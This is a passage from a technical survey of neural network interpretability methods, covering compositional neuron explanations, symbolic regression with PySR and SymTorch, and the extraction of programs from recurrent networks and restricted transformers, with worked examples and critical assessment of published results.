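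The optimal search is still slow. At 5,768 seconds per neuron, it would take 34 days to explain all 512 neurons in the layer on a single graphics card, while beam search with the new bounds would take less than 18 hours. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) introduced an earlier guided beam search that was slightly faster on Broden than beam search with the new bounds, at 102 seconds per neuron.

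#### How often beam search misses

On Broden, the optimal search often returned a different formula from beam search. The IoU columns are averages over the neurons where the two formulas differed:

| Network | Different formula | Higher IoU | Beam search IoU | Optimal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

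The gains are small, and in AlexNet and DenseNet-161 the averages are close to the 0.04 cutoff, so many of these neurons barely match anything in the library. For most purposes, beam search finds a formula that fits almost as well, but this holds only for formulas of three concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin warn that their bounds may be too loose for long formulas, so no one knows how far beam search falls short on the ten-concept formulas that Mu and Andreas used.

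A small gain in IoU can change the explanation. For one ResNet-18 neuron, beam search returned "balcony interior OR indoor control tower OR home dinette", with an IoU of 0.088. The best formula is "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.100. Beam search must have dropped "table AND dining room" after the second step, because otherwise it would have found the full formula in the third.

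Beam search and the optimal search sometimes return formulas that have the same IoU but imply different things about a neuron. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that the neuron does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no such images, so it does not support that claim. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, and the dataset does contain flowers in dining rooms.

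### The activation threshold and the choice of concepts

Which formula is best depends on the threshold and the list of concepts. La Rosa and colleagues objected in 2023 that formulas fitted to the strongest activations leave most of a neuron's behavior unexplained. They divide the activations into several ranges and look for a formula for each.

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used five activation ranges for the neurons of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. With human labels, the average IoU was 0.219 for the lowest range and 0.070 for the highest. But the lowest ranges often get a default formula built around a common concept such as "building", which the search returns when nothing matches well. The scores are therefore highest where the formulas are least informative, probably because weak activations and common concepts both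 cover large areas. IoU values for different thresholds are not comparable.

The list of concepts can cause worse errors. When La Rosa and Gilpin matched a bird classifier's neurons to ADE20K's labels for everyday scenes, "pool table" was among the concepts that best fit the strongest activations. Its IoU was 0.33, eight times the usual cutoff, even though the classifier's training images contain no pool tables.

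Their solution lets the user name any concept, which a segmentation model then finds in the images by assigning a label to every pixel. They asked 100 people to rate the relevance of the resulting formulas from 1 to 5. For the bird classifier, the average was 4.3, compared with 1.5 for formulas based on the ADE20K labels. Users can also add a concept that seems to be missing. One neuron's formula consisted of terms such as "brand name" until the researchers added "shop" and "window shop", which fitted better.

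This makes the library easy to extend, but the result still depends on which concepts the user thinks of and on the segmentation model. For the strongest activations in the scene classifier, formulas based on human labels and formulas based on the segmentation model's labels shared only 56 percent of their concepts. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player".

Yan and colleagues measure how much a label depends on the sample of images. They draw 100 new samples from the same images, with replacement, and rerun the search on each. They then report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the runs, which shows when several labels fit about equally well. The method can't detect when the right concept is missing from the library, because its guarantee assumes that the library contains it.

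### Using formulas to fool the model

IoU measures whether a neuron is active where a concept appears, not whether the neuron affects the model's answer. To investigate this effect, Mu and Andreas used the formulas to design inputs that the model would get wrong. They studied neurons just before the output, where the weight from a neuron to a class shows how strongly the neuron favors that class.

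One neuron that pushes the model toward "swimming hole" has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When the researchers made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Another neuron pushes the model toward "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room". The researchers used the language model's "nobody" neuron in the same way. They paired a premise about three women preparing a meal with the sentence "The ladies are cooking". When they changed that sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model predicted a contradiction, although the new sentence doesn't contradict the premise.

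The formulas clearly helped predict the models' mistakes, at least in these hand-made examples, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons caused the mistakes. Making the water blue also fooled networks with other architectures, which don't contain that neuron, and Mu and Andreas suggest that all these networks learned the same bias from their training data. To isolate the neuron's effect, researchers would have to change the image while holding the neuron's activation fixed.

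Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, or a missing formula as proof that it doesn't. They leave open whether formulas could replace neurons in a working network, as Huang and colleagues replace MLPs and Hayes and colleagues replace attention matrices. The optimal search doesn't show whether they could either, because it maximizes the same overlap score.

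## Building candidate formulas with symbolic regression

Mu and Andreas fitted formulas to neurons by combining yes/no concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Symbolic regression similarly builds numerical formulas by combining a component's inputs and adjustable constants with operators from a library, such as +, ×, sin and exp. It searches for both the formula and the values of its constants, whereas ordinary regression fits only the constants, such as the slope and intercept of a straight line, in a formula the researcher has chosen.

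Symbolic regression works best on components with only a few inputs and outputs. An MLP in a language model has thousands, so researchers either compress its activations first or train a network whose parts each handle only a few numbers.

### How the search works

The software stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and inputs or constants at the ends. The usual measure of complexity is the number of nodes. The formula (a + x)² has four nodes, namely a, x, the plus and the square. The count depends on how the formula is written, since the equivalent x² + 2ax + a² has 11 nodes, as *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026) points out.

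Changing a constant slightly changes the predictions slightly, so a standard optimizer can find good constants by small steps. No series of small steps leads from a plus to a sine. Most programs therefore choose the operators with a genetic algorithm, in which formulas compete and the winners produce altered copies. One of the best known is PySR, which Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes. With the settings given there, it works like this:

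1. Create 40 populations of 1,000 random formulas with three nodes each, such as 3.2 + x₁.
2. Draw 12 formulas from a population and compare their errors, with a penalty for sizes that have been common recently. The best one wins with a probability of 90 percent. Otherwise the second best gets the same chance, and so on.
3. Copy the winner and mutate the copy. A mutation may change a constant, swap one operator for another, insert a node or replace a whole branch with a single input or constant. One time in a hundred, take two winners and exchange branches between them instead, which is called crossover.
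4. Put the result in place of the oldest formula in the population.
5. After many such rounds, simplify all the formulas algebraically and fit their constants with a standard optimizer.
6. Update a list of the most accurate formula found so far at each size, copy some formulas from one population to another, and return to step 2.

Removing the oldest formula instead of the worst one keeps a population from filling up too early with variants of one high-scoring formula. Cranmer simplifies only occasionally because simplification would delete formulas such as x·x − x·x, which equals zero but can become x·x − x·y through a single mutation.

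### From 100 data points to a formula

The documentation page PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* has a small example. The data are 100 random points with five inputs, x₀ to x₄, and an output computed as 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. The search may use +, ×, cos, sin, exp and 1/x. It returns this list:

| Nodes | Best formula | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.43 | 42.35 | – |
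| 3 | x₀·x₀ | 3.44 | 1.26 |
| 5 | x₀·x₀ − 0.28 | 3.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | x₀·x₀ + cos(x₃) | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| 8 | x₀·x₀ + 2.457 cos(x₃) | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 10 | x₀·x₀ + 2.538 (cos(x₃) − 0.197) | 0.00 | infinite |

The last formula is the right one, since 2.538 × 0.197 is 0.5. The three irrelevant inputs never appear in the list.

The score shows how much each extra node helps. It is the drop in the logarithm of the error, divided by the number of nodes added:

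score = −ln(error / previous error) / (nodes − previous nodes)

Going from one node to three gives a score of ln(42.35 / 3.44) / 2, or 1.26. The two nodes that subtract 0.28 hardly reduce the error, so their score is only 0.01. By default, the software combines this score with accuracy to pick a formula from the list.

In this example the error drops to zero at ten nodes, which makes the choice obvious. A trained network rarely computes such a simple function, so the error usually keeps shrinking as the formulas grow. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, argues that the common rules for choosing one formula from the list have no rigorous justification, although they can completely change the result. He prefers to choose the formula that minimizes the total information needed to state the formula, its constants and the remaining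 errors.

### How fast the trees multiply

Suppose a tree may contain one input, constants, the one-input operator 1/x and five two-input operators (+, −, ×, ÷ and power). The number of possible trees, before the constants have values, is:

| Nodes | Trees of that size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 5 | 522 |
| 7 | 16,302 |
| 10 | 3.4 million |
| 15 | 42 billion |
| 20 | 576 trillion |

Many of these trees are duplicates. With an adjustable constant a, for example, ax and x/a describe the same family of functions. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, generated all formulas with up to ten nodes from these operators. The resulting 5.2 million formulas, including some rewritten versions such as 2x for x + x, represented only 134,234 distinct functions.

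Searching every formula up to a size limit guarantees finding the best one within that limit, as long as the optimizer also finds the best constants. According to Desmond, a full search up to ten nodes takes about 200 hours of processor time, and even much faster computers would raise the limit by only about one node.

A genetic search can reach longer formulas, but it can also miss short ones. Desmond describes a test on 100,000 noise-free points from the standard normal bell curve, whose formula needs only seven nodes. The exhaustive search found this formula, while PySR and three other programs found only approximations. A fifth program, Operon, found the right function but used 11 nodes. If a genetic search finds no good formula for a component, a short one may still exist.

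### Recovering physical laws

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) connects PySR to PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. The user wraps a component of a trained network and runs the network on sample data while the software records the component's inputs and outputs. PySR then searches for a separate formula for each output. The user can replace the component with the chosen formulas and continue training the rest of the network.

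The clearest results come from graph neural networks that predict how bodies move under forces. Each network has two MLPs. One computes a message for each pair of bodies, and the other turns the sum of a body's messages into its acceleration. Tan and colleagues simulated four force laws in two dimensions and fitted formulas to two message entries per law. When messages could have 100 entries, only four of the eight formulas had the right form. All eight had the right form when the researchers limited messages to two entries or gradually pruned them to two during training, although a few lacked one direction or contained a small stray constant.

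For a force that falls off with the square of the distance, one of the formulas was, apart from constants,

m₂ (Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³

Here m₂ is the mass of the other body, Δx and Δy are the differences in position, and r is the distance. The formula is expected to mix Δx and Δy because the second MLP can undo any linear mixing of the two directions. The formula leaves out the mass of the body itself. Tan and colleagues explain that the first MLP can compute accelerations directly instead of forces, in which case this mass cancels. In this respect, the formula describes the network better than the textbook law would.

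This formula has 18 nodes and an error of 0.013. The best formula with ten nodes had an error of 0.084, hardly better than the 0.089 of a constant, so an exhaustive search that stopped at ten nodes would have found nothing useful. The genetic search took about ten minutes on an Apple M4 Max chip, but the researchers made it easier by giving it Δx, Δy and r instead of the raw coordinates. The network's structure also helped, because it let PySR fit each of the two MLPs separately. If each MLP has N candidate formulas, this means testing 2N candidates, whereas fitting both at once to the raw data means testing N² pairs.

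**Solutions of known equations.** Tan and colleagues also trained networks on ten data points each, with a penalty for violating the physical equation that governs the system. The formulas they extracted are close to the true solutions:

| System | True solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x) · exp(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · exp(−1.981t) |
| Traveling wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
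| Damped oscillator | 1.005 exp(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | exp(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The formula recovered for the oscillator is not exact, although the abstract describes the recovered solutions as exact. It lacks the phase shift of 0.1, and its slightly low frequency seems to compensate. The training penalty also already included the equation that each network was solving.

**Lorenz dynamics.** The Lorenz system is a set of three short equations whose solutions are chaotic. The researchers used a random linear map to turn its three variables into ten, then trained a network to compress the ten back to three and predict how they change. After a linear transformation, the extracted formulas trace the same two-lobed shape as the Lorenz equations, though they look different because the network learned its own coordinates.

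On the training trajectory, the formulas had nearly twice the network's squared error (15.5 against 8.2), but on 200 new trajectories they were more accurate than the network. Tan and colleagues present this as a success, and it is one for predicting the system. But the formulas fall short here as an explanation of the network, because they must differ from it wherever they correct its mistakes. The search could use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are enough to write the Lorenz equations, so it favored the true dynamics over whatever the MLP had learned.

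### Replacing MLPs in a language model

Tan and colleagues then turned to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each of its MLPs takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for symbolic regression. To reduce the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They then ran PySR on 6,000 samples to search for eight formulas per MLP.

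They tested each layer separately and replaced the MLPs in order, starting with the one whose replacement did the least harm. The original model's perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text was 10.79. The table shows how much it rose when they used formulas, when they kept the real MLP but compressed its inputs and outputs, and when they skipped the MLP altogether:

| MLPs replaced | Formulas | Compression only | MLP skipped | Speed gain with formulas | Memory saved with formulas |
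|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 158 MB (2.7%) |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 630 MB (10.7%) |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 1,103 MB (18.7%) |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% | 1,575 MB (26.8%) |

Tan and colleagues conclude that compression causes more of the damage than the formulas do, because the first two columns are nearly equal for small numbers of layers. But in the model's second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by 1,982.

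Replacing up to seven layers with formulas avoided only a fifth to a third of the damage that skipping them caused, and these were the layers that the model could most easily do without. Some of this benefit may come from the average output, which PCA normally adds back when it restores the full set of numbers. The researchers did not test replacing each MLP with its average output, so it's unclear how much the formulas contribute beyond a constant.

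Tan and colleagues' measurements show that replacing five or more MLPs to speed up the model does not give the best available trade-off between speed and perplexity among models of similar size. With five replaced, the model had a perplexity of 14.21 and processed 5,302 tokens per second. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an ordinary smaller model, had the same perplexity and processed 6,048. Tan and colleagues nonetheless report that the versions with one to seven replaced MLPs offer the best trade-offs.

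None of this makes the MLPs readable. Each of the 32 inputs is a weighted mixture of all 1,536 coordinates, chosen for how much it varies rather than for its meaning. A formula that multiplies the third mixture by the seventeenth is short, but a reader can't tell what it means. D-RASP avoids this problem in small transformers by giving every entry of an input a meaning, such as the frequency of one token.

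Even with few inputs, a trained network may be too irregular for a short formula to describe well. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) penalized networks during training for reacting sharply to small changes in their inputs. Across 20 datasets, this raised the R² of the extracted formulas (the share of variance they explain) by 0.05 on average. But smoothing can make the network itself worse, and the formula then describes a simpler network than the one people would want to use. On a dataset of California house prices, one smoothed network had an R² of 0.56, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary network.

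### Turning recurrent networks into programs

Researchers had already extracted whole programs this way from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state, a short vector that serves as memory. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called MIPS. It first searches automatically for the smallest network that solves a task with perfect accuracy. It then simplifies the weights and looks for a discrete pattern in the hidden states.

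In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states form four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits. In other networks, the states lie on a regular grid and stand for whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

Once the hidden states are bits or whole numbers, a finite table can describe every update, so the network is now a finite-state machine. MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce its tables. For binary addition, it found two bits of memory, one for the output and one for the carry. Both are computed from the two input bits and the old carry. The new output is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are, which is how people add on paper. Michaud and colleagues used a proof checker to confirm that the program correctly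 adds any two binary numbers, including ones that weren't tested.

The simplification step makes the programs much easier to read. Both programs for the sum of the last five numbers are correct, but the one from the unsimplified weights is full of constants such as 198 and 483, while the one from the simplified weights stores the last five numbers and adds them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of which the networks themselves performed perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when it saw only examples of inputs and outputs, and 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved were not among them. There were two main kinds of failure:

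- **Noise.** Some hidden states were too distorted to fit the grid, which put wrong numbers into the table. A person could still guess the rule, but the search for an exact formula failed.
- **Continuous memory.** Networks that found the most frequent number in a sequence stored information in continuous values, so they were not finite-state machines at all.

The computation also grows quickly with the number of bits, because MIPS tries every way of assigning clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

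### Training a transformer that is easy to match

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to transformers by changing the architecture. Its Discrete Transformer builds on an earlier restricted design called Transformer Programs. Each component appends its result as a new entry in a growing list of single numbers, instead of adding it to a shared residual stream.

An attention head copies one number from one position. Each small MLP reads two entries from the list and returns one number. At first the components read soft mixtures of entries and positions. During training, a temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, which forces each component to read specific entries or positions. The prediction is a weighted sum of the entries in the list.

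Zhang and colleagues use a different kind of library for each type of component. For attention heads, the library is a fixed list of two hypotheses: the head always attends the same number of positions back, or it selects the largest or smallest value within a recent window. For each MLP, they run PySR on recorded inputs and outputs to find an expression such as 2u₁ + u₂. They then work backward from the prediction, substituting each formula into the next.

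Take the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With x for the current bit and p for the previous one, which two heads both fetch, one MLP computes

v = 3.57 (p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

and the prediction is −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p. Multiplying this out gives roughly x + p − 2xp, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. The four failures were binary addition (0.99), balanced parentheses (0.98), binary division by three (0.67) and the motion of a charged particle in a magnetic field (0.02). In the paper's table, MIPS solves 21 of the same 24. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values that MIPS can't represent, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operators can't express,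 such as recognizing palindromes, so these success rates are for a favorable selection of tasks.

The architecture has limitations. A model whose MLPs read two numbers failed to compute the parity of three bits, while one whose MLPs read three numbers succeeded. Allowing four made the formulas for some other tasks less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the larger search space. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer. Most of the models had only one or two layers, and all the main tasks used sequences of ten numbers. The program for a running total adds the value nine places back, which is correct only for sequences of ten numbers.

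The method's biggest limitation is that it can't explain an existing model. It requires training a new one from scratch, which may solve the task differently. When the researchers removed the MLPs from a model that finds the larger of two numbers, the model stopped computing the answer arithmetically and instead used an attention head to select the larger number.

### Formulas compared with a fixed list

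Symbolic regression can combine operators into functions that no hand-written list would contain, such as the damped wave in the oscillator example. It can also adjust details such as thresholds. The is-pure primitive might have matched the sorting model's MLP if its threshold had been lower, and symbolic regression with a suitable step operator could fit that threshold to the data.

Symbolic regression builds formulas from a fixed list of operators, so it can't find a function that needs a missing one. PySR's operators take only one or two numbers at a time. Huang and colleagues have a single primitive for "keep only the largest", which works for any vocabulary size. Building the same function from arithmetic operators would require a separate formula for each token, each comparing that token's entry with all the others. For components that act on a whole vector of token frequencies, a short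 list of vector functions is the better library.

The fixed list is also faster to search, because it has only 14 candidates for an MLP with one input variable. The PySR searches in these studies took from a few minutes to several tens of minutes, even for very small components.

A flexible search can also produce formulas that fit the data but have little to do with the computation. Tan and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct multiply three-digit numbers and fitted a formula to its answers. Instead of x₀x₁, the software chose

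x₁ (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin(x₀)))

The correct product was on the list of best formulas, but the scoring rule ranked this one higher. The researchers interpret the extra term as a sign of systematic errors. It seems more likely that the search used the sine to fit scattered wrong answers, since nothing suggests that the model takes the sine of 484 when multiplying it by 726.

An MLP in one of the Discrete Transformers shows the problem more precisely. The model computes the AND of two bits, x and y, and the formula for the MLP is

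0.19 (3.28 (x − 0.49) / (y − 0.52) − 3.06)

With this formula in place, the program gives the right answer for all four pairs of bits. But the formula divides by zero at y = 0.52, while a small MLP of this kind has a finite output for every input. The data contain only zeros and ones, so they can't rule this formula out, and many others would fit them equally well.

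## How the candidates multiply when a component has several inputs

An MLP with one input variable is quick to match because Huang and colleagues have at most 14 candidates to test. But an MLP in a transformer reads everything earlier parts have added to the residual stream. In the exact D-RASP translation of a model with four layers of four heads, the first MLP has 10 input variables, the second 55, the third 280 and the fourth 1,405. Pruning removes most of these inputs, but even two or three make the search much harder.

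### Counting the candidates

The simplest inputs are single bits. A function of s bits gives an answer, 0 or 1, for each of the 2^s combinations of inputs, so there are 2^(2^s) such functions. No library could list them all for long, but it can build candidates for several inputs from the functions it has for one. Suppose it applies one of 14 functions to each input and combines the results from left to right, each time by adding, multiplying or taking the smaller value. That gives 14^s × 3^(s−1) candidates. Each one needs a least-squares fit and a run of the model. The last column assumes that the two together take one second:

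| Inputs | Functions of that many bits | Candidates from the library | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 14 seconds |
| 2 | 16 | 588 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 256 | 24,696 | 7 hours |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,037,232 | 12 days |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 43,563,744 | 1.4 years |

These figures assume a fixed order of inputs. Since (x + y)z differs from x + yz, allowing other orders would add more candidates.

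The number of possible formulas for a neuron grows in a similar way as the formulas get longer, but the researcher can limit them to three concepts. The network determines how many inputs a component has, and a candidate that ignores one of them may miss part of what the component does.

### Searching one component at a time

The counts multiply again when a program has several components to match. For five MLPs with one input each, there are 14⁵, or 537,824, ways to assign them primitives, but choosing for one MLP at a time takes at most 5 × 14 = 70 tests. The gap is wider for attention matrices, which have up to 100 combinations of primitives each. Four of them have up to 100 million joint choices, but matching them one at a time takes at most 400 tests.

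Huang and colleagues therefore match one component at a time, starting from the lowest layer. For MLPs this order is more or less forced, since a later MLP has readable inputs only if the earlier ones on its path have matches. A greedy search takes the best option at each step and never goes back.

A greedy search can miss combinations that work. Suppose a pruned program gives the same output as the model on every input, and two of its MLPs still need a match. For the first MLP, candidate A gives a match accuracy of 95 percent and candidate B gives 94, so the search picks A. With A in place, the best candidate for the second MLP reaches only 88 percent, but with B in place it would reach 93. The search therefore finds no match for the second MLP, although picking B would have led to a match for both.

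The same can happen with weight matrices. Every replacement has to keep at least 95 percent of the pruned program's match accuracy, so the first one may use up nearly all the permitted loss. A later matrix then keeps its learned numbers even if a primitive describes it well. Keeping the ten best partial choices at each step, as Mu and Andreas do for neuron formulas, would catch some of these cases but take roughly ten times as much computation.

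A joint search has its own weakness. If one MLP squares a number and the next takes the square root, "copy" is a perfect replacement for the pair, although neither MLP copies anything. Testing "copy" on the first MLP alone would reveal the squaring.

### Splitting an MLP into one-input parts

Huang and colleagues avoid most searches over several inputs by MLP splitting. They replace an MLP that reads several variables with a sum of MLPs that read one variable each:

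f(x₁, …, xₛ) ≈ f₁(x₁) + … + fₛ(xₛ)

The second stage of pruning trains the new MLPs to keep the model's final outputs close to the originals, and removes any MLPs that don't matter. For an MLP with four inputs, the search shrinks from about a million candidates to 4 × 14 = 56.

Splitting has two drawbacks. It makes the program longer before pruning: the translation of the four-layer model has 16.2 million lines with split MLPs but would have 331,700 with whole ones. The split MLPs are also newly trained, not taken from the model's own weights, so a primitive that matches one describes a stand-in. The only evidence linking that primitive to the original MLP is the match accuracy of the whole program.

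A split can be exact only if the effect of changing one input never depends on the others. The logical functions AND and XOR both break this rule, but with different consequences. (XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) If all four pairs of bits are equally common, the sum with the smallest squared error is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4 for AND and the constant 1/2 for XOR:

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | Best sum for AND | XOR | Best sum for XOR |
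|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The sum for AND is wrong by 1/4 in every row, but it exceeds 1/2 only when both inputs are 1. If the next step depends only on whether the value is above 1/2, the split causes no errors. No sum of one-input functions can be thresholded this way to give XOR. In any such sum, the values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the first two can't both be below a threshold while the other two are above it.

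Of the 16 functions of two bits, 14 can be computed exactly by adding a separate function of each bit and applying a threshold to the sum. For three bits the number is 104 out of 256, and for four bits it is 1,882 out of 65,536, or less than 3 percent. If trained MLPs computed arbitrary functions, splitting them into one function per input would therefore rarely work.

In practice, an MLP with several inputs can usually be split into parts that each take one input. In the programs that Huang and colleagues print, 88 percent of the MLP operations have a single path as input. This figure probably overstates how many of the original MLPs could be split, because an MLP split into three parts can count three times, while an unsplit one counts once. It also includes any MLP that had only one input left after the first stage of pruning. But the paper's results tables show only two decompiled models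 for which splitting failed outright, one of which copies strings with no repeated pair of tokens. A third model, for brackets nested up to two deep, fell below 90 percent match accuracy after splitting but recovered in the last stage of pruning.

The other failure is a clear case of XOR. The model has to recognize strings with an even number of a's. Because training shifts all positions by a random amount, the model can't tell the string's length from the current position alone. An attention head therefore retrieves the position of the start marker, and the MLP compares it with the current position. The string may end if both positions are even or both are odd. Either position alone gives no information about the answer, so a sum of one-input functions can't compute it.

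### Keeping one input or combining them all

For MLPs that they can't split, Huang and colleagues have a separate list with just two kinds of primitives. "Keep input i" returns one of the inputs unchanged and ignores the rest. The Cartesian product has one entry for every combination of entries from the inputs:

product(j₁, …, jₛ) = min(x⁽¹⁾[j₁], …, x⁽ˢ⁾[jₛ]) / Z

Here x⁽¹⁾[j₁] is entry j₁ of the first input, and Z is the sum of these minimums over all combinations, so the entries of the product add up to 1.

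If every input stands for a single token, the product stands for a single combination of tokens. For example, if the vocabulary is A, B and C, the first input is B and the second is A, the product has nine entries, with a 1 for (B, A) and 0 everywhere else. If the inputs are mixtures of tokens, the product is spread over several combinations. For the inputs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), the pairwise minimums are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum, 1.4, gives about 0.36, 0.36, 0.14 and 0.14.

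An MLP with s inputs has only s + 1 candidates on this list, so three inputs need four tests instead of 24,696. However, the output can be large. With three inputs, the product has 16³, or 4,096, entries for 16 tokens, and would have about 3.4 million for 150 tokens, the number in the sorting task.

The matrices that take the product as input grow with its size. A select operation that compares one 4,096-entry variable with another needs a matrix of 16.8 million numbers. If each variable had 3.4 million entries, the matrix would need about 11 trillion.

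A match with the Cartesian product is also less informative than a match with "keep only the largest". When each input is a single token, the matrix C that translates the product into the residual stream can assign a separate output to every combination, so it can reproduce any function of those inputs. The match shows that the MLP responds to combinations of inputs, but a reader has to look at the later matrices to see which combinations matter.

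This flexibility requires enough data to cover the possible input combinations. The MLP in the even-length model takes two positions as inputs, so the product could in principle express its rule exactly, but neither primitive matched it. One possible reason is that the researchers fit C to 20,000 samples. With 150 positions, there are more than 11,000 possible pairs of a start position and a current position, and the samples would probably miss many of them. C gives no useful output for a pair missing from the samples, which would lower match accuracy. A person looking at the MLP's outputs can spot the alternation between odd and even from a single string.

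### Copying a string with repeated tokens

The Cartesian product does match the MLP in a model that copies strings of 16 different tokens. A token may occur several times, but no pair of neighboring tokens may repeat. Huang and colleagues extracted this program:

| Line | Result | Operation | Reads | Matrix or function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | select | pos as both query and key | Learned matrix |
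| 2 | a1 | aggregate | token, weighted by s1 | |
| 3 | s2 | select | pos as both query and key | Shifted diagonal |
| 4 | a2 | aggregate | token, weighted by s2 | |
| 5 | triple | element_wise_op | token, a1 and a2 | Cartesian product |
| 6 | s3 | select | triple as both query and key | Learned matrix |
| 7 | a3 | aggregate | triple, weighted by s3 | |
| 8 | logits1 | project | a3 | Learned matrix |
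| 9 | prediction | softmax | logits1 | |

Lines 1 to 4 retrieve the token two places back (a1) and the token one place back (a2). Line 5 combines them with the current token, so each position has a single variable for the last three tokens.

Suppose the input is 3 5 3 7 and the model has already produced 3 5 3, so the next token should be 7. The program for strings with no repeated token would mix the 5 and the 7, because both follow a 3. Line 6 also checks the token before the current 3. That token is 5, so the program looks for a position preceded by 5 and then 3, and only the position of the 7 qualifies. Line 7 retrieves the triple there, 5 3 7, and line 8 passes its last token to the logits.

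The final model depends on the product, since its predictions go wrong when the researchers split the MLP. But the task doesn't require a product. At training step 3,300, the same model used no MLP and instead added the scores from two selectors. One gave a high score to positions where the previous token equals the current one, and the other to positions where the token two back equals the token before the current one. A position that passed both tests scored twice as high as a position that passed one, so the softmax gave it nearly all of the attention.

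This is the AND example again, with the softmax acting as the threshold. The earlier program also has nine lines, but it's easier to read because it never builds the large variable. It also describes its model better, with a match accuracy of 99 percent both before and after the researchers insert primitives, compared with 94 and 91 percent for the final model.

### Transformers whose MLPs read two variables

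If researchers train the model themselves, they can limit the number of inputs in advance. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer that converts directly into a Python program. Every component reads a fixed set of named variables and writes its result to a new one. A variable takes one of k values, where k is the length of the longest input in the algorithmic tasks. (A second type of variable holds whole numbers, for counting.)

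Each attention head has a table with one key value for every query value. A position attends to the nearest other position whose key has the listed value, or to the first token if there is none. Each MLP reads two variables with k possible values each, so it has only k² possible inputs. For k = 8, a table of the MLP's outputs on all 64 pairs describes it completely.

Running a small MLP 64 times gives the right table, so this step needs no library and no search through the 8⁶⁴ (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) possible tables of this size. With three inputs, the table would have 512 rows for k = 8 and 32,768 for k = 32, the setting that Friedman and colleagues used for news text.

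As in the Discrete Transformer, the model samples its discrete choices, such as which variable a head reads, from learned probabilities during training. The temperature falls as training proceeds, which concentrates the samples on the most probable options. After training, the researchers keep the most probable option for each choice, so the program computes exactly what the final model computes.

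One of the programs checks whether round and curly brackets are properly nested. An attention head copies the previous token, and an MLP takes it and the current token as inputs. The MLP outputs 13 if a round bracket closes a curly one or a curly bracket closes a round one. Heads in the next layer detect the 13 and pass information about the mismatch to later positions. Splitting this MLP would not have worked, because deciding whether two brackets are of different types is another XOR, but the MLP's table is easy to read.

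Friedman and colleagues tested seven tasks on inputs of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. Accuracy is the percentage of single tokens predicted correctly, which is more lenient than counting whole strings:

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of code | Lines after removing redundant code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100.0 | 324 | 160 |
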